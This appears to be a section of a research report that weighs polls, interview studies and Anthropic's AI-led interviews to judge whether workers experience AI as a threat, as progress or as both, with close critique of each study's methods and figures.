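The same person, with the same beliefs, can appear threatened by AI on some questions in this table and not on others. Suppose the translator from the earlier examples thinks she has a one-in-five chance of losing her job to AI within five years, and this worries her. She would not call that outcome "very likely", though she might call it "somewhat likely", and she would not tell Ipsos that AI will replace her. But she would tell Gallup's telephone interviewer that she is worried, and she could not strongly agree that her job is safe.

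Part of the spread comes from how researchers group the answers. The 3–4% and the 18% come from the same Gallup question, and the second figure is larger because it includes "somewhat likely". The 78% includes workers who agreed only mildly with ADP's statement that their job was safe, those who had no opinion and those who disagreed. If ADP had counted only those who disagreed, the share would have been much lower.

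Workers' answers also depend on the period they are asked about. In 2017, about one in four American workers expected technology to eliminate their job when Gallup asked about the next 20 years, according to AlbanyCEO's *One in Four US Workers Say Technology Will Eliminate Job* (2017). When Gallup asked about the next five years, only 5% of graduates and 16% of other workers expected it. Gallup's telephone question specifies only "the near future", which one worker may take to mean this year and another the next ten years.

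Gallup's five-year forecast also measures cognitive insecurity, while its telephone question measures affective insecurity. This difference may be one reason the telephone question gives the higher share.

Fox News and Gallup each asked workers how they felt about losing their own job to a specific cause. Their samples were separate and their wording differed somewhat, but they found nearly the same share, about three in ten. That is a reasonable estimate of how many American workers had some fear of displacement in 2026. The larger figures in the table cover broader concerns, such as the economy as a whole or job threats from any cause.

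### Accounts that workers volunteer

Polls can show that workers are worried, but not what they think their employers have done to them. Some workers explain this at length online. In *Algorithmic anxiety*, Shekhar and Saurombe (2026) studied 1,454 comments from a 2025 Reddit thread to learn what AI does to the psychological contract, meaning the unwritten expectations between employees and employers, such as loyalty and effort in return for security and fair treatment. A worker who trains her replacement and then loses her job may feel that her employer has broken this contract, even if it has kept to the written one.

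The researchers grouped the comments into seven themes. Several describe losses that a question about layoffs would miss, such as eroded identity, devalued expertise and cynicism about being told to adapt. Others concern technostress and shattered trust in companies. When a computer program sorted the comments by vocabulary, the largest topic was corporate power and workplace politics (20.6%), followed by job loss and replacement (17.9%). Words associated with anger appeared mostly in comments about companies. Commenters blamed "greedy executives" and consultants more than they blamed the technology, which suggests that they felt threatened by what employers chose to do with AI.

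Shekhar and Saurombe used two programs to measure the tone of the comments, and the results conflicted. VADER, which adds up scores for individual words, rated 52% of the comments positive and 33% negative. A language model of the BERT family, which takes the surrounding words into account, rated 12% positive and 51% negative. The researchers read comments on which the programs disagreed most and found a good deal of sarcasm. In one, "Great news, everyone gets to retrain for jobs that do not exist yet!", VADER had counted "great" as praise.

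They therefore trust the negative result more, but admit that they cannot confirm it. Some commenters may have felt both relief and distress, and joking may have helped others to cope. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a kappa of 0.24 for agreement between the two programs, which would be low but better than chance. It also reports that VADER rated 659 comments positive that the other program rated negative. If that count is right, the programs agreed on at most 28% of the comments, which is no better than chance. The comments do include sarcasm, but the percentages for tone deserve little weight.

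Self-selection is a bigger problem. The thread's title was "Hey people who lost their jobs to AI, what happened?", so someone whose new software saved her two hours of filing a day had no reason to reply. Even a title inviting every kind of experience would have attracted mainly people who had something to say and liked posting on Reddit. Shekhar and Saurombe acknowledge this bias and warn against using their data to estimate how many workers have bad experiences with AI. They suggest that the votes for the most popular comments, over 10,000 in some cases, show that the stories resonated more widely. But people also vote for comments because they find them funny or pity the writer.

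No one checked whether the commenters had lost a job, or whether AI was the reason. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the people it dismissed can rarely tell. Shekhar and Saurombe treat the layoffs in the comments as facts, but anonymous posts are too weak as evidence for that. The posts are better evidence of how people who believe they lost their job to AI make sense of the loss. Many of their accounts sound like regressive narratives in which the worst moment is discovering that the employer felt no obligation to them.

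### Jobs in general and one's own job

People fear for jobs in general more than for their own, and this is the main objection to the view that workers mainly experience AI as a threat. In a March 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten registered voters believed AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. About one in ten expected the opposite, and about a third said it was too soon to tell. But about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their current job.

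Other surveys show the same gap. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years, while Young and Mendez found that 6% of workers expected AI to replace them. Differences in wording and period exaggerate this contrast, but Young and Mendez found that workers were much less negative about AI's effect on their own line of work than about its effect on the workforce as a whole. Those who used AI at work were even more positive about their own line of work.

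News reports can hide the gap between concern about jobs in general and concern about one's own. *Poll*, an article by the radio station AM 1460 The Answer on a survey by Noble Predictive Insights, has a headline about the 70% of Americans who are "concerned" that AI will take jobs, but its text refers to people who are very concerned about AI taking "their" jobs. A reader could easily conclude that 70% of Americans fear for their own jobs.

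Workers can consistently expect fewer jobs overall and feel safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would have been right to think their own job was safe. Employers can also shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Most of the harm would then fall on people looking for work, whom a survey of employees does not reach. This may be one reason the share of adults under 30 in Pew's surveys who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

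Some workers may still be too confident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to think misfortunes are more likely to happen to others than to themselves. On the other hand, a nurse knows which parts of her day a chatbot could take over, but she knows about other people's jobs mostly from the news, where stories about replacement are common. The polls cannot show which of these explains the gap.

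The objection does show that figures like the 71% who expect fewer jobs should not count as evidence that workers experience AI as a threat in their own jobs. Those respondents are making a forecast about the country, and people can expect fewer jobs nationally without feeling threatened themselves.

But the same objection does not apply to Gallup's trend questions, because they concern the worker's own job. Differences in wording can help explain why one poll finds 27% and another 6%, but not why the share rose from 15% to 27% between 2021 and 2026 on a question that Gallup had not reworded since 2018. The share who thought they were likely to lose their job within five years also rose. Some workers who had felt safe evidently no longer do, even if most of them are still more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own.

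Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Young adults in particular had become more sceptical, including about its effect on jobs. The earlier improvement and the small dip in Gallup's telephone poll between 2023 and 2025 suggest that fear can also fall.

Fear is rising among workers, but it is still a minority experience. In August 2026, more than seven in ten American workers did not say they were worried about technology making their job obsolete. If worry kept growing at its average pace since 2021, half of them would be worried by about 2036. At the pace of the past year, that would happen by about 2030. Both dates are crude extrapolations.

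Defenders of the threat view can answer that questions about job loss don't measure qualitative insecurity, such as the insurance claims handler's. Many people who wrote on Reddit about their devalued expertise might have told Gallup that they were not worried, if they had kept their jobs. To count such workers, a pollster would have to ask about the pay, status and content of their own jobs. The Ipsos question about the worker experience comes closest, but it combines lost jobs with greater pressure and covers workers across the whole economy.

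## The view that most workers describe progress or little change

Some interviewers have asked workers in detail about the pay, status and content of their own jobs, and most of those workers described progress or little change. They said that AI had taken over dull work, that they had new things to learn, or that the job would stay much as it was. On this view, polls about fear measure what people think might happen rather than what their working days are like.

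In the Gergens' terms, the claim is that progressive and stability narratives together outnumber regressive ones. This is easier to support than it sounds, because it covers two of the three forms and could be true even if nobody's job had improved. The researchers whose interviews support it counted positive and negative opinions, or answers to single questions, so applying the three labels to their findings is this report's interpretation.

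### A motorway company two years on

Oliveira, Carvalho and Faria (2025), in *AI Integration in Organisational Workflows*, come closest to counting how many workers see AI positively or negatively. They studied a company that runs motorways in Portugal, which began using AI to inspect road surfaces in January 2022 and also has software robots that enter and check data. In July and August 2024 they interviewed the general manager, three department directors and six operational staff. All ten said their tasks had changed. Eight saw AI as positive and two as negative.

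The interviewers asked what people did before AI and what they did now, so the answers describe how work changed. One employee recalled spending hours sorting data that a robot now sorts instantly. Another had stopped checking every case by hand and looked into discrepancies instead. Some of these progressive narratives began with fear. A director remembered "widespread fear that robots would take our jobs" at the beginning, and several people said this had faded once they saw what the tools did.

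At the motorway company, all four managers were positive, and both critics were among the six operational staff. One critic told a plainly regressive story, in which AI added work because someone had to validate everything, and colleagues had already gone because of automation. The other was the employee who had praised the robot for sorting data, but who also said, "I don't feel more productive; I feel more monitored." The researchers' table lists this person as negative, though "ambivalent" would fit better. Everson (2025), in *Exploring Employee Attitudes and Behaviors Related to AI Technology*, also found both optimism and anxiety among 13 healthcare technology professionals.

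### What 24 employees expected

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, asked about features of a job that polls on layoffs don't cover. Between January and April 2024 they interviewed eight IT workers, eight restaurant and bar staff and eight medical specialists from 22 organisations. In each hour-long interview, people spent the first half answering questions about their present job, then answered the same questions again while imagining that they worked with an AI of their choice. A waiter could picture a robot that carries plates, and a doctor a program that fetches patients' histories.

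One group of questions covered job decency, meaning the minimum that any job should offer, such as reasonable hours, security, fair pay and room to grow. The other covered meaningfulness, which concerned purpose and included autonomy, challenge, relations with colleagues, social image and recognition. The table gives the answers to six of the questions about the future. Some rows do not add up to eight because the paper does not account for every answer.

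| Expected with AI | IT (8) | Service (8) | Healthcare (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 5 shorter | 6 the same, 2 worse | 5 shorter, 3 the same |
| Work-life balance | 4 better, 3 the same | 2 better, 6 the same | 5 better, 3 the same |
| Job security | 4 unafraid of layoffs, 3 less secure | 4 secure, 3 less secure | 5 secure, 3 less secure |
| Meaning of the work | 6 still meaningful, 2 less so | 5 still meaningful, 3 still boring | 7 still meaningful, 1 less so |
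| Social image | 5 the same, 2 lower or at risk | 8 higher | 6 the same, 1 lower, 1 more genuine |
| Recognition | 6 the same, 2 less | 4 the same, 4 less | 4 the same, 4 less |

Of the 24 workers, 21 expected no change in the meaning of their work and three expected a loss, though three of the 21 were service workers who already found their jobs boring and thought AI would leave them that way. Workers who hoped for improvement mostly hoped to gain time. IT and healthcare workers expected AI to share their workload, while most service workers saw no reason for their hours to change, since customers would still come when they liked.

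Ghosh and colleagues report that IT and healthcare workers expected a lower social image, because the public might think AI did most of their work. But five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight healthcare workers expected their image to stay the same. The researchers' rule was to record a decline whenever a group was split between "no change" and "worse", because even a few worried people point to a risk. That rule is sensible for designers looking for problems, but poor for describing what most people in a group said. All eight service workers expected a better image, because everyone would see that they could work with AI.

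The paper, however, understates participants' concern about job security. It says that they did not view AI as a threat to their security, yet nine of the 24 expected to be less secure. Ten expected less recognition. One doctor described a form of qualitative insecurity, explaining that much of the respect colleagues give comes from remembering small details about a patient that others have missed. This would count for little once an AI reminded everybody.

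These views are all predictions. The eight IT workers used chatbots or coding assistants every day, but two of the service workers had only tried ChatGPT out of curiosity, and few of the healthcare workers had used any AI in their jobs. Most of the workers who said little would change were comparing a job they knew with a machine they had imagined a few minutes earlier.

### Less paperwork, more people

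Staff at Austria's public employment service were also imagining future AI, but they had long experience of computer systems they disliked. For *The taming of sociodigital anticipations*, Zenkl (2025) interviewed 23 of them at nine branches between August and October 2023. Seventeen advised jobseekers on the front line, and six ran a branch or department. One counsellor estimated that 80% of the time went on computer systems and 20% on talking to clients, and another described himself as "a living form field".

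Despite these complaints, most of the counsellors wanted more technology. They imagined AI doing the tasks they hated, such as documentation, data entry and a first selection of training courses, which would give them time for clients again. They would keep counselling and the final decision for themselves, arguing that a machine could not read a client's face or understand a shy person. Zenkl calls this "taming": the counsellors imagine a version of AI that solves their present problems and still requires their work, rather than rejecting AI or simply accepting what others predict about it.

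The counsellors' story is a comedy in the Gergens' sense, a decline followed by a recovery, except that the recovery hasn't happened. It depends on how the agency uses the time AI saves, which the counsellors don't control. If AI halves the paperwork, the agency could give each counsellor more time per client or more clients. Zenkl points out that the tamed futures leave the agency's targets and reporting rules unchanged, although these created much of the paperwork.

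Swedish office workers had similar hopes. In *What Employees Expect from AI*, Edh, Hedenmo and colleagues analysed 15 focus groups with about 60 white-collar staff at a lighting manufacturer, a supplier of small components and a technology consultancy. Participants wanted AI to take over what some called "death tasks", such as meeting notes and time reports, and one dreamed of an "AI buddy" for company. They found it much harder to say what they would do with the time saved. Compared with similar groups the researchers had held at the same companies five years earlier, employees pictured administrative help more vividly, and their expectations focused less on society at large.

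The researchers were surprised that fear of being replaced was "essentially absent". Participants thought job losses were more likely to affect others, the same gap that appears in the American polls. One believed the people at risk were those who refused to learn anything about AI. But a participant at another of the firms found it "a bit scary" that AI might replace people in some areas.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

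*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated tasks from their own occupations, 844 in total, on how much they wanted an AI to do each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The survey first asked them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

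The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks, and the researchers count only these as positive. This cutoff excludes milder support, since a rating of 2 still means that a worker would "slightly" like to hand the task over. The average was 2 or below for only 6.2% of tasks. Workers usually wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. Across all occupations, workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their job.

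The workers also gave spoken answers to an open question about how they envisioned using AI in their daily work. Of these workers, 28% voiced some fear or concern, and 23% of that group feared replacement, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the university's own summary, gives the 23% as if it applied to all respondents. Because the question was about plans for using AI, the 6% covers only workers who raised replacement unprompted and can't be used to estimate how many feared it.

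Wanting to be rid of certain tasks also does not amount to a progressive narrative. A clerk may want AI to do her filing and still worry about what her employer will do with her afterwards. Workers also often wanted to stay involved. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for 47.5% of tasks they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. If employers automate whatever the experts consider feasible, some workers who welcomed help with routine work will have more of their work automated than they wanted.

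An older survey shows that this partial optimism predates AI agents. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a January 2024 poll of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. Amazon sponsored the poll, but the researchers designed it independently. Respondents said how they expected new technology and automation, including robots, to affect five aspects of their own work. For each aspect, the researchers subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. American workers scored +35 points for learning and career growth and +30 for safety and comfort, but −1 for pay and −5 for job security. No other country had a negative score on any aspect, though Britain and Australia scored only +1 on job security.

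Net scores are weak evidence of stability. Britain's +1 could mean that almost everyone expected no effect, or that positive and negative expectations were about equally common. The American pattern is more informative, because many of the same workers must have expected technology to help them learn without making their jobs safer.

### Three reasons to expect little change

A worker may say "nothing much will change for me" for any of three reasons, some of which are likely to last longer than others.

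One reason workers describe little change is that AI has changed little for them so far. This was true of most of the service workers Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, and it is still true of the many employees who rarely or never use AI at work. Such a stability narrative is accurate about the past, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the same person would describe the year an AI tool arrives.

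Other workers think AI cannot do their job, but their reasons differ. The Austrian counsellors mostly argued that a machine can't interpret gestures or feel empathy. That argument gets weaker as AI improves, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. An IT worker argued that someone has to be accountable and the law cannot hold an AI responsible. One doctor thought people would never like hearing a diagnosis from a robot, even one much more accurate than a human doctor. Better AI would not refute these last two arguments, but a change in liability law might undo the IT worker's, and patients might get used to hearing diagnoses from robots.

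Zenkl gives a reason to be cautious about all such statements. When the counsellors insisted on human supervision, they were also arguing against their own redundancy. They may well believe supervision is necessary, but they would have had reason to say so to a visiting researcher even if they didn't.

The third reason is that the worker could easily find another job. The evidence for this is indirect, because the interviewers asked about job security and not about job offers. All eight healthcare workers felt secure in their present jobs, mainly because there are too few doctors, and some restaurant staff mentioned a lack of competent people. A shortage protects workers in two ways, since their employer needs to keep them and a competitor would hire them if they lost their jobs. One doctor expected city hospitals to need fewer doctors once they had AI, and planned to open a practice in a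 village if that happened. Someone in that position can expect AI to take her job without expecting her life to get much worse. In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, she sees a threat and judges that she can cope with it, though her confidence would last only as long as the shortage.

A worker might say "My job is safe" because they have never seen the tool, because they have tested it and found that it does the job poorly, or because they have other job offers, so an interviewer has to ask which reason applies.

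### Who is missing from these studies

The interview samples are small. Even if Oliveira and colleagues had chosen their ten interviewees at random, the true share of positive views in the company could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For the 21 of 24 who expected their work to keep its present meaning, the range would be about 68% to 97%, a majority even at the low end. But neither sample was random, and combining the studies would not help because they asked different questions. AI-led interviews can reach far more people, 1,250 in one project, though they also depend on who agrees to take part. The surveys by Shao and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues are large enough, and they support the claim that many workers want help with routine tasks, but they did not ask workers for their stories.

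People who have already lost their jobs are also missing. The motorway study says at one point that this problem does not apply, because the company dismissed nobody as a result of AI, but later lists it as a limitation. One interviewee spoke of colleagues lost to automation. That account and the claim that nobody was dismissed could both be accurate if, for instance, the company did not replace people who left.

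However, the missing workers are unlikely to overturn the claim about "most". With eight positive views in ten, the company would have had to lose more than six unhappy people for every ten who stayed, or over a third of its original staff, before positive views became a minority. Among operational staff alone, where four in six were positive, losing just over a quarter would be enough, and some employers have surely cut particular departments by that much. More usually, studying only those who remain omits the worst stories, but most workers would still be positive if the others were counted. The Reddit thread about jobs lost to AI has the opposite fault, so both sources can contain honest accounts while having almost no people in common.

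Loyalty to the employer, or caution about it, is harder to rule out. Branch managers nominated the Austrian counsellors, a company contact helped to choose the motorway staff, and the Swedish firms ran 12 of the 15 focus groups themselves. Participants may therefore have given more favourable answers because they sensed that these were expected. Armstrong and colleagues found that workers who felt valued by their employer were more optimistic about automation. Loyalty may have influenced their answers, or they may have had good reason to expect that an employer who had treated them well would continue to do so.

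Two findings suggest that loyalty is not the whole explanation. The Austrian counsellors were scathing about their agency's software, which one called "cancerous", so they were evidently willing to criticise their employer. Ghosh and colleagues recruited through social media and word of mouth rather than through employers, and still found that most participants expected their work to stay meaningful. However, nine of their 24 participants were worried about job security, compared with almost none in the Swedish groups. Ghosh and colleagues asked about job security directly, while the Swedish researchers did not, so the difference may be due as much to the questions as to how participants were recruited.

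The most serious problem with this view is the timing of its evidence. The Austrian interviews date from 2023, the motorway interviews and those by Ghosh and colleagues from 2024, and the Stanford survey ended in May 2025. Since then, worry about losing one's job to technology has risen in Gallup's polls. People at the motorway company had worked with AI for two and a half years and remembered being more afraid at the start, which is evidence that fear can fade with experience. But the tools there inspected road surfaces and checked transactions, and being used to them does not mean people are used to AI agents that can take on a much larger part of an office job.

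## The view that the same worker holds hope and fear together

On a third view, most workers' accounts of AI contain both improvement and decline, so classifying workers as threatened or content, or their stories as negative or progressive, presents a false choice. One employee at the Portuguese motorway company praised the robot that sorted data but also felt more monitored. The researchers' table allowed only "positive" or "negative".

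The claim is easy to overstate, because a workforce can contain both hope and fear without any one person feeling both. One worker can also have a hope and a fear that are largely unrelated. If she hopes AI will let her leave work earlier and fears faked videos, that doesn't make her account of her work ambivalent.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) quotes an early-years educator who comes closer to ambivalence. The educator has an AI write daily observations of the children for their parents, and likes that it copies the educator's own style. But the educator hides this from colleagues because of the stigma, and now worries that someone would notice the difference in quality in an observation written without AI.

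### How Anthropic Interviewer works

The educator was one of 1,250 professionals whom a language model interviewed about AI at work. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops and sells the AI model Claude, ran the interviews with a version of Claude that it calls Anthropic Interviewer. The process had three stages:

1. **Planning.** Staff gave the model their research goals, their hypotheses about each group of workers and some advice on good interviewing. The model drafted questions and an order for them, and human researchers edited the plan.
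2. **Interviewing.** Each participant had a text chat of 10 to 15 minutes with the model, which followed the plan but adapted its follow-up questions to the answers.
3. **Analysis.** A researcher worked through the transcripts with the model to answer the research questions and choose quotations. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts by theme and counted how many people had mentioned each one.

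Participants also answered a short survey, so some of Anthropic's percentages come from survey answers and others from a model's reading of a conversation.

Anthropic recruited all participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, but required them to have a main job other than crowdwork. It recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals, mostly writers and visual artists, and 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines. Almost half of the general sample worked in education, computing, or arts and media, a much larger share than in the workforce as a whole. The goal of their interviews was to learn how people "integrate AI tools into their professional workflows", which assumes that they use these tools at work.

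### Satisfied now, anxious about later

In the survey, 86% of the general workers said AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future, while 41% felt secure and believed human skills are irreplaceable.

Anthropic does not report how many people were both satisfied and anxious, but with 65% satisfied and 55% anxious, the overlap must be between 20% and 55%. Between 41% and 55% must have both saved time and been anxious about the future. About half of these workers therefore reported a present benefit and a fear about the future. This is good evidence that the two often go together, though saving time is a modest kind of hope.

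On security itself, the workers look more divided into two groups. The shares who felt secure and who felt anxious add up to 96%, which suggests the analysis put nearly everyone in one group or the other. Some may have been torn, like a trucking dispatcher who was looking for the personal touches that a machine can't supply but doubted the industry would need them in the long run.

The 55% is also about twice the share of American workers who told Gallup they worried about technology making their job obsolete. Anxiety about AI's impact on one's future can include worry about losing status or doing duller work, which Gallup's question doesn't cover. A model that searches a whole conversation for signs of anxiety also has more chances to find some than a pollster who asks one question.

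Anthropic stresses that only 8% of the general workers expressed anxiety without any clear plan for dealing with it. That is about one in seven of those who were anxious. Of the anxious workers, a quarter set limits on their use of AI and another quarter changed their role, for example by specialising or taking on more responsibility. But workers with a plan may still have poor prospects. An educator who insisted on always writing lesson plans without AI had protected a part of the job worth keeping, but an employer could still cut the post. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was preparing to leave the profession and retrain in another trade.

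Another 48% of the interviewees considered moving towards managing AI systems. A communications professional expected AI to take over most of the job, leaving only prompting, training and quality control. Like the payroll clerk's "I am worried, so I am retraining", this forecast cannot be classed as hopeful or fearful until the speaker says whether supervising a machine would be better or worse than writing.

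### Creatives fear competition, scientists want more help

Among the creatives, 97% said that AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. A photographer had cut the turnaround for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three. Since nearly all of them saved time, nearly every creative who feared for the future had also benefited from AI. Anthropic does not say what percentage had this fear, but it reports economic anxiety throughout the interviews. A voice actor said that some kinds of voice work, such as industrial recordings, had essentially died.

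Workers' accounts mix good and bad in different ways. One artist feared for their own position, worrying that they would have to sell AI-generated pictures to keep up with the market. A creative director said, "I fully understand that my gain is another creative's loss", thinking of a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. The director's account is a progressive narrative in the Gergens' terms, because the director's own situation had improved, but it is told with some guilt. A researcher who codes only for positive and negative remarks would class the two accounts together.

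Anthropic also had a model rate the emotions in each interview. Game developers and visual artists scored high on both satisfaction and worry. These scores are averages for each occupation, however, so they could come from workers who each felt both emotions or from a mix of satisfied workers and worried ones.

The scientists mostly did not fear losing their jobs to AI. Some relied on knowledge nobody had written down. A microbiologist described growing a bacterial strain where each step had to start when the cells reached a particular colour, and said one had to see the differences to understand them. Others thought AI could not yet form hypotheses or run experiments. In 79% of their interviews, not trusting AI enough was the main barrier to using it, and a mathematician said checking its output took as long as doing the work. Yet 91% wanted more help from AI in their research.

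The scientists' accounts are mixed too, but they combine hope with frustration at how little AI could do, whereas the creatives feared it would do too much. As AI improves, a scientist who is tired of checking made-up references should feel some relief, but she may also come to face the voice actor's problem. AI has become much better at research since the interviews, which took place before December 2025, so some of the scientists' reasons for feeling safe have already weakened.

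### Hope and alarm in 80,508 interviews

Later in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to its interviewer. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries who accepted within a week. They included students and people without jobs, and they talked about their lives as well as their work. The report's central finding is that hope and alarm coexisted as tensions within each person rather than dividing people into camps.

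The interview prompted people to express both hope and fear. The model first asked what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. About 99% described a hope and 89% a concern, so nearly everyone expressed both. The most common concern was that AI is unreliable (27%), and 12% complained that it is too restricted, neither of which is alarm about AI's power. Only 22% raised jobs and the economy, although this concern predicted a person's overall feeling about AI better than any other.

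Anthropic paired five benefits with the harms that compete with them, such as learning with the loss of one's own ability to think, and had a model record whether each person discussed each side anywhere in the interview. People mentioned both sides of a pair between 1.6 and 3 times as often as would be expected if the two were unrelated. The link was strongest for emotional support and dependence on AI, and weakest for the pair closest to this report's subject, economic empowerment and economic displacement.

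The published figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that 8% of the interviewees mentioned both hope and fear about their livelihood. Economic empowerment came up in 28% of interviews and displacement in 18%, so chance alone would put both in about 5% (0.28 × 0.18), and multiplying by 1.6 gives about 8%. On that estimate, about 38% of people mentioned at least one side, and only about one in five of those mentioned both. Anthropic's researchers also write that on this tension "the groups diverge".

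The 8% figure probably underestimates how many people felt both, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about pay or layoffs, and people don't mention everything they feel. Even so, it is far too low to suggest that each person feels this tension. People seem more conflicted about how AI affects their thinking or their friendships than about how it affects their income.

Freelancers were the most likely to combine hope and fear about economic matters. Among freelance creatives, 23% had already benefited economically from AI and 17% had already felt precarious because of it. Entrepreneurs and other independent workers reported real economic gains far more often than employees of institutions did (47% against 14%), while worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across occupations. A freelancer who works faster with AI can take on more clients, though so can her competitors, while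 an employee may just be given more work.

Anthropic acknowledges that asking for hopes and then for concerns may have encouraged people to dwell on tensions, but argues that if question order explained everything, the link would be about equally strong for all five pairs. This is a fair argument that question order isn't the only cause. The result is also partly explained by the simpler fact that some people write longer answers and mention more of everything, which would push all five figures above chance. But longer answers alone would not easily explain why emotional support and dependence go together so much more often than economic hope and fear.

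### One set of transcripts, several headlines

Anthropic summarised the interviews in its first study as mostly optimistic, and released all 1,250 transcripts, with the participants' consent, so others could check its reading. Within days, jp8585, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, announced a very different result. *We ran Anthropic's interviews through structured LLM analysis* gave as its main finding that 85.7% of the interviewees, or about 1,071 people, had "unresolved tensions".

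Both summaries can be correct, because they count different things. Anthropic found positive sentiment in most of the topics people discussed, while the reanalysis counted people with at least one unresolved tension. Suppose a teacher speaks warmly about using AI for lesson ideas, marking schemes and letters to parents, but says she is less sure of her own spelling these days. If every interviewee were like her, three-quarters of the topics would be positive and every person would have an unresolved tension.

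jp8585's announcement gives two examples of tensions: efficiency against quality, and convenience against skill. These are sensible categories for studying how people use AI, but they are very broad as evidence of hope and fear. A scientist who finds AI quick but has to check its references faces a trade-off between efficiency and quality, yet may feel no fear. The tension between convenience and skill is closer to hope and fear, since someone who is losing a skill may be losing what her employer pays for. Counting ambivalent accounts of work would require a narrower rule, such as including only people who describe both a gain and a loss in their own jobs.

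The word "unresolved" is also a problem, because few people will settle in fifteen minutes what they think of an ongoing change, and the interviewer did not necessarily ask them to. A coder who treats every trade-off as unresolved unless the speaker explicitly settles it will find tension in nearly every interview. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the model agreed with human coders. The 85.7% is best read as the share of people in whose interviews a model could find some trade-off.

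Van Nuenen and colleagues show how such a check works and how much the result can depend on the threshold. They used a language model to code the same 1,250 transcripts for ways in which AI hides a worker's part in a result. One category, "voice opacity", covers text that no longer reveals the personality or attitude of the person who sent it. The model coded a case as "clear" if the worker named the problem and as "potential" if the worker only described something that could lead to it, such as using AI for emails. Counting both clear and potential cases, they found voice opacity in 61.8% of the transcripts. Only 29% of those cases were clear, or about 18% of all transcripts.

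Two people then coded 50 of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels. One agreed exactly with the model on 83% of the judgements (a kappa of 0.66) and the other on 86% (0.70). Agreement was much lower for one category, whether a worker could stand behind AI-assisted work as her own, where kappa was about 0.25. A model can therefore code decently on average but still code poorly for the idea a researcher cares about. "Unresolved tension" is at least as abstract as that category, so the model's labels for it need to be checked separately.

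Neither party was neutral. Anthropic sells the technology, and jp8585 wrote in the same discussion that using these tools is an incredible feeling but that "the sense of dread is always there in the corner". The reanalysis found more or less the same mix of feelings in everyone else.

### How AI-led interviews compare with human-led ones

No published experiment has had both AI and human interviewers ask workers about AI and their jobs. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. The AI and the humans used the same guide to ask about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Guven and colleagues call it the first direct comparison of data quality, though *AI Conversational Interviewing*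 (2024) had already described a small study in which students were randomly assigned to an AI or a human interviewer and asked about political topics.

| | AI-led (20 interviews) | Human-led (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
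| People who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took three seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took 39. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance. But with so few interviews, Guven and colleagues could not rule out that answers to the AI are less specific by up to about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, which would be a real loss. They also warn that their results do not apply to expert interviewers or face-to-face conversations. They used a small model that runs on a local computer, and a stronger one might do better.

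Many short answers may be better for finding mixed feelings than for collecting stories. An interviewer who asks 31 questions has more chances to hear about both a gain and a loss than one who asks 14, so AI-led interviews may produce more mixed accounts partly because they cover more topics. To tell a story, a worker needs time to link events and explain what they meant to her. Anthropic's interviews lasted half as long as these, which left little time for that.

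Older evidence on the depth of chatbot interviews is less encouraging. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023), three chatbots interviewed 399 people. The answers were relevant and clear but rarely contained people's specific motives or examples from their own lives. The models behind those chatbots are long out of date, but when a report quotes a dozen vivid interviews out of 1,250, the rest may still lack that kind of detail.

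An AI interviewer is supposed to be consistent because it does not get tired or dislike anyone, but that holds only while the model stays the same. Before interviewing 571 people in Germany about migration for *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Wuttke, Lang and colleagues tried a newer model with their existing instructions. It lost track of the conversation and asked far too many questions, so they went back to the old one. Guven and colleagues had to discard four interviews from their first day because the AI repeated itself and, in one case, wrote long irrelevant passages. Consistency can also be a drawback, because a model that tends to steer people may steer all 1,250 interviewees, while a human interviewer with the same habit affects only the people she interviews.

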